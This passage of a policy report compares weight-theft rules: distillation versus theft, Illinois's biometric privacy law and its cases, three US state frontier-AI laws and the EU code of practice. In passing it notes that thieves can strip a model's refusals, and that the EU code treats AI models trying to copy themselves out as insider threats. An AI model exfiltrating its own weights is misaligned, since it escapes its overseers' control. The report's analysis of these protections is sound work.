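Developers may also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning because it is especially useful for training an imitation, but this protection can fail too. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI process that let them move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation cheaper.

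### An imitation is not a copy

Someone who steals weights gets the whole model, including abilities that nobody has noticed yet, and can run it the same day. A distiller has to train its own model, which takes chips, engineers and time. That model learns mainly what the distiller asked the original about and will usually be weaker, though a company that adds good training of its own could match or beat the original on some tasks.

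The developer also keeps some control over distillation, because it can close a distiller's accounts. If this keeps the distiller out, the distiller learns nothing from the developer's next model. But the developer cannot withdraw what the distiller has already learned, just as it cannot recall stolen weights.

The difference between distilling a model from its answers and stealing its weights matters most for dangerous abilities. If a public model reliably refuses to help with an attack, a distiller gets no answers about that attack to train on, although general skills such as programming may still carry over. A thief with the weights can remove the refusals and use the ability directly.

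## Legal duties: Illinois's biometric law and the rules for model weights

Vetting staff, encrypting memory and blocking USB ports all cost money, and a custodian that skips these measures may not be the one harmed by a theft. Lawmakers can give custodians a reason to spend the money by making carelessness expensive. Illinois did this for biometrics in 2008 with an act that lets individuals sue a company before any theft occurs. The newer American state laws on model weights leave enforcement to attorneys general and require a developer to report a theft only if someone is killed or hurt.

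### Fingerprints at the checkout

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) explains why biometrics needed rules of their own. People can change a stolen social security number, but with biometrics, "once compromised, the individual has no recourse".

Companies were then testing fingerprint payments in Chicago. An earlier version of the bill named one of the services, Pay By Touch, which was being tested at banks, grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Its owner went bankrupt the year before the act took effect, and customers did not know who would end up with their fingerprints. The danger was that the fingerprints would be sold lawfully rather than stolen. The act bans companies from selling biometric data or otherwise profiting from it.

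Before a company collects a fingerprint, iris scan, voiceprint, or scan of a hand or face, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get written consent. It generally needs consent again before sharing the data. It must also publish a retention schedule, and destroy the data once the original purpose is met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Employers can make consent a condition of the job, which leaves many workers little choice.

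The security duty is vaguer. A company must use "the reasonable standard of care" in its industry and protect biometrics at least as well as its other confidential data. The first requirement may be easy to meet if the whole industry is careless.

The act covers only private organisations, so it would not apply to an agency like OPM. It also exempts contractors while they work for state or local government, and financial institutions subject to a federal privacy law. Photographs do not count as biometric identifiers, but scans of face geometry do.

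Anyone "aggrieved by a violation" can sue. The winner may recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if greater, plus legal fees.

### Suing without an injury

The amusement park company Six Flags took a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass, and his mother sued because nobody had asked for written consent. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that he could count as "aggrieved" under the state's biometric law without showing any harm beyond the violation itself.

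In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court ruled by four votes to three that every fingerprint scan without proper consent was a separate violation. The fast-food chain's employees scanned their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use work computers. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 workers. The majority replied that trial judges could award less, and suggested that the legislature look at the question.

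An employer with 100 workers who each scan a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, collects 50,000 scans a year. When each scan counted as a violation, the employer could owe $50 million a year at the lower rate of $1,000 per violation. In August 2024 legislators amended the act so that repeatedly collecting the same biometric from the same person by the same method counts as one violation. At the same rate, the employer can now owe at most $100,000 for collection, however many years the scanning went on.

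The amendment treats repeated disclosures in the same way, but only when they go to the same recipient. An employer that sends its workers' fingerprints to a payroll company and a cloud company without consent can still owe damages for both disclosures. This extra liability is sensible because each recipient holds another copy.

Facebook agreed to the largest settlement under the act, $650 million, over software that suggested names for the faces in people's photographs. Google later settled a similar case for $100 million. In 2022 a jury found against the railway company BNSF over the fingerprints of about 45,600 truck drivers, which led to an award of $228 million. The judge threw it out, and BNSF settled for $75 million. All three cases were about consent, and none began with a theft.

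Critics mainly argue that if the employer never loses the data, a missing form has not harmed the worker, since someone who presses a finger on a time clock every day knows that it reads fingerprints. Yet the employer may have to settle a weak case because losing it could mean bankruptcy. Lawyers take a large share of the settlements, and the threat of lawsuits may also discourage companies from using biometrics where they would improve security.

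The critics had a good case against the size of the damages possible before 2024. Their objection to liability without injury is weaker, because a thief can search stolen data privately, leaving victims with no bill or bank statement to show a court. The OPM settlement paid only people who could show financial hardship, and most of its money went back to the Treasury. If Illinois had required proof of injury, companies would have faced little legal risk for storing fingerprints carelessly.

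A better criticism is that the act makes missing paperwork easier to punish than poor security. A lawyer can prove much more easily that a consent form doesn't exist than that a company fell below its industry's standard of care. A company can therefore remove most of its legal risk by collecting signatures, even if it leaves its database poorly protected.

### Did companies collect less?

Some companies withheld or withdrew products. Sony does not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, in Illinois. In November 2021, months after a judge approved its settlement, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face recognition system and delete the templates of more than a billion people. The company cited wider public concern and unclear regulation, so it is hard to say how much the Illinois act contributed.

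The act also gives companies a reason to match biometrics on users' own devices. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court dismissed a claim about Apple's fingerprint and face readers because the data stayed on devices users controlled. Apple's design cannot be a response to the lawsuits, though, since the company introduced its fingerprint reader in 2013, before most of them. The ruling is therefore better evidence that the act gives companies a reason to use this design than that it caused them to adopt it. These examples also provide little evidence about employers, who faced many of the lawsuits and could often comply by adding a consent form.

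### Three state laws on model weights

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026.

The three laws share much of their wording. Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights", including from insiders. A large developer is one that has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and has trained, or begun to train, a model using over 10²⁶ calculations. The laws do not define "unreleased", but it probably means weights the developer has not published, including those of a model it sells through an interface.

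The table compares their rules with the EU's code of practice. The state rules come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law.

| Rules | When a developer must report stolen weights | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Start |
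| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | If the theft "results in death or bodily injury" | 15 days | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same condition | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same condition | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
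| EU code of practice | After any serious breach, with or without an injury | 5 days | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act | 2 August 2025; enforcement a year later |

If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model and runs them on its own machines, none of the three state laws requires the developer to report the theft, because nobody has been hurt. If the service later uses the model in an attack that kills someone, the developer has to report only if it can connect the death to the stolen copy, which it cannot see. All three laws also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent danger to life, but it applies only to incidents that already meet the definition, so it does not make the theft reportable.

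Legislators had considered a broader rule. According to the New York State Senate, the state's original bill counted "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights as an incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In California, amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of incident to those causing actual harm and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis for the State Assembly.

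A narrow definition keeps a small state office from receiving a report of every suspicious login. Secrecy is a weaker reason for a narrow definition, because all three laws already exempt incident reports from public records requests. A rule that covered confirmed thefts but not attempts would also keep the number of reports small.

California must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 2027. Because of the injury condition, a summary that lists no stolen weights will be poor evidence that none were stolen. Other laws, such as the rules on what listed companies must tell investors, may still require companies to make some thefts public.

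### Promises that become binding

None of the three laws sets a minimum level of security. Developers choose their own practices but must by law follow the ones they publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that the commitments in a California framework are legally binding, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation.

This makes promises that used to be voluntary legally binding, but it also rewards a developer for promising less. A company breaks the law if it promises to stop foreign intelligence services and fails, but not if it promised only to stop criminals. The fines may be too small for this to matter much, since $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large.

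SB 315 makes Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have financial ties to the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published under the act, so it could read caveats like the ones Anthropic removed from its list of controls. The developer may require auditors to read sensitive documents on its premises and take no copies. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

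The auditor has to assess the company's internal controls and decide whether the company has substantially complied with the act, but not whether its security is good enough for the model. A company with a modest framework could therefore pass every year and remain an easy target for a nation-state.

A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ calculations creates another gap. If developers learn to train models more efficiently, a model below the threshold could be as dangerous if stolen as an older one above it, but the clause on weights would not apply to it. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

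### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to protect them adequately. *Recital 115*, part of the act's explanatory introduction, lists accidental leaks and model theft among the dangers. The code of practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as voluntary and lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral among its signatories, but not Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Signatories get a "presumption of conformity", which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a strong incentive to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act and show in some other way that they do.

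The Commission was due to begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the act, a developer with €20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the most an American state can demand for one violation.

Signatories must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and criminals. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the code, describes the outside attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. That is close to the third of RAND's five classes. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out. Unlike the state laws, the code therefore sets a minimum, but that minimum is not aimed at the intelligence services of major powers.

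It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. This makes sense because a stolen model loses value once a better one is free, but "less capable" is hard to judge. A model might be worse than a free one at most tasks but better at finding flaws in software, and a developer could still call it less capable to save money.

### Who can sue, and who counts the copies

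In Illinois, a person can sue a company that mishandles their fingerprint, but only the attorney general can seek penalties under the state laws on model weights. New York's and Illinois's laws on weights explicitly rule out private lawsuits. One reason for the difference is that the people a stolen model might later harm do not know beforehand that they will be affected.

Enforcement by an attorney general can still be expensive for a company. Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric law, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion, more than twice Facebook's settlement in Illinois. But Texas can demand up to $25,000 for each violation, and one company can commit millions of them, while a developer that loses its weights through one broken promise may have committed only one.

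The Illinois biometric act imposes duties that apply before any data is lost. It does not require a company to report a theft, but a company that keeps fingerprints too long breaks the law even if no one steals them. The state laws on model weights also impose duties in advance, but these mostly concern documents, and the developer largely decides what goes in them.

The two kinds of law also treat copies differently. The biometric act limits them indirectly by requiring companies to delete data and to get consent before sharing it, but it does not require companies to count copies. California, New York and Illinois do not limit the number of copies of a model or require developers to track them. The EU code comes closest to requiring tracking. Its security appendix asks signatories to keep a registry of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, though they can use a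 different measure if it achieves the same purpose. The code does not limit the number of copies.

None of these rules on weights sets a date for deleting an old model, either. Signatories of the EU code have to protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them, unless the model becomes exempt sooner because a better free one exists. This duty gives them some reason to delete models they no longer use, though storing a few terabytes is cheap and a company may want its old models for research.
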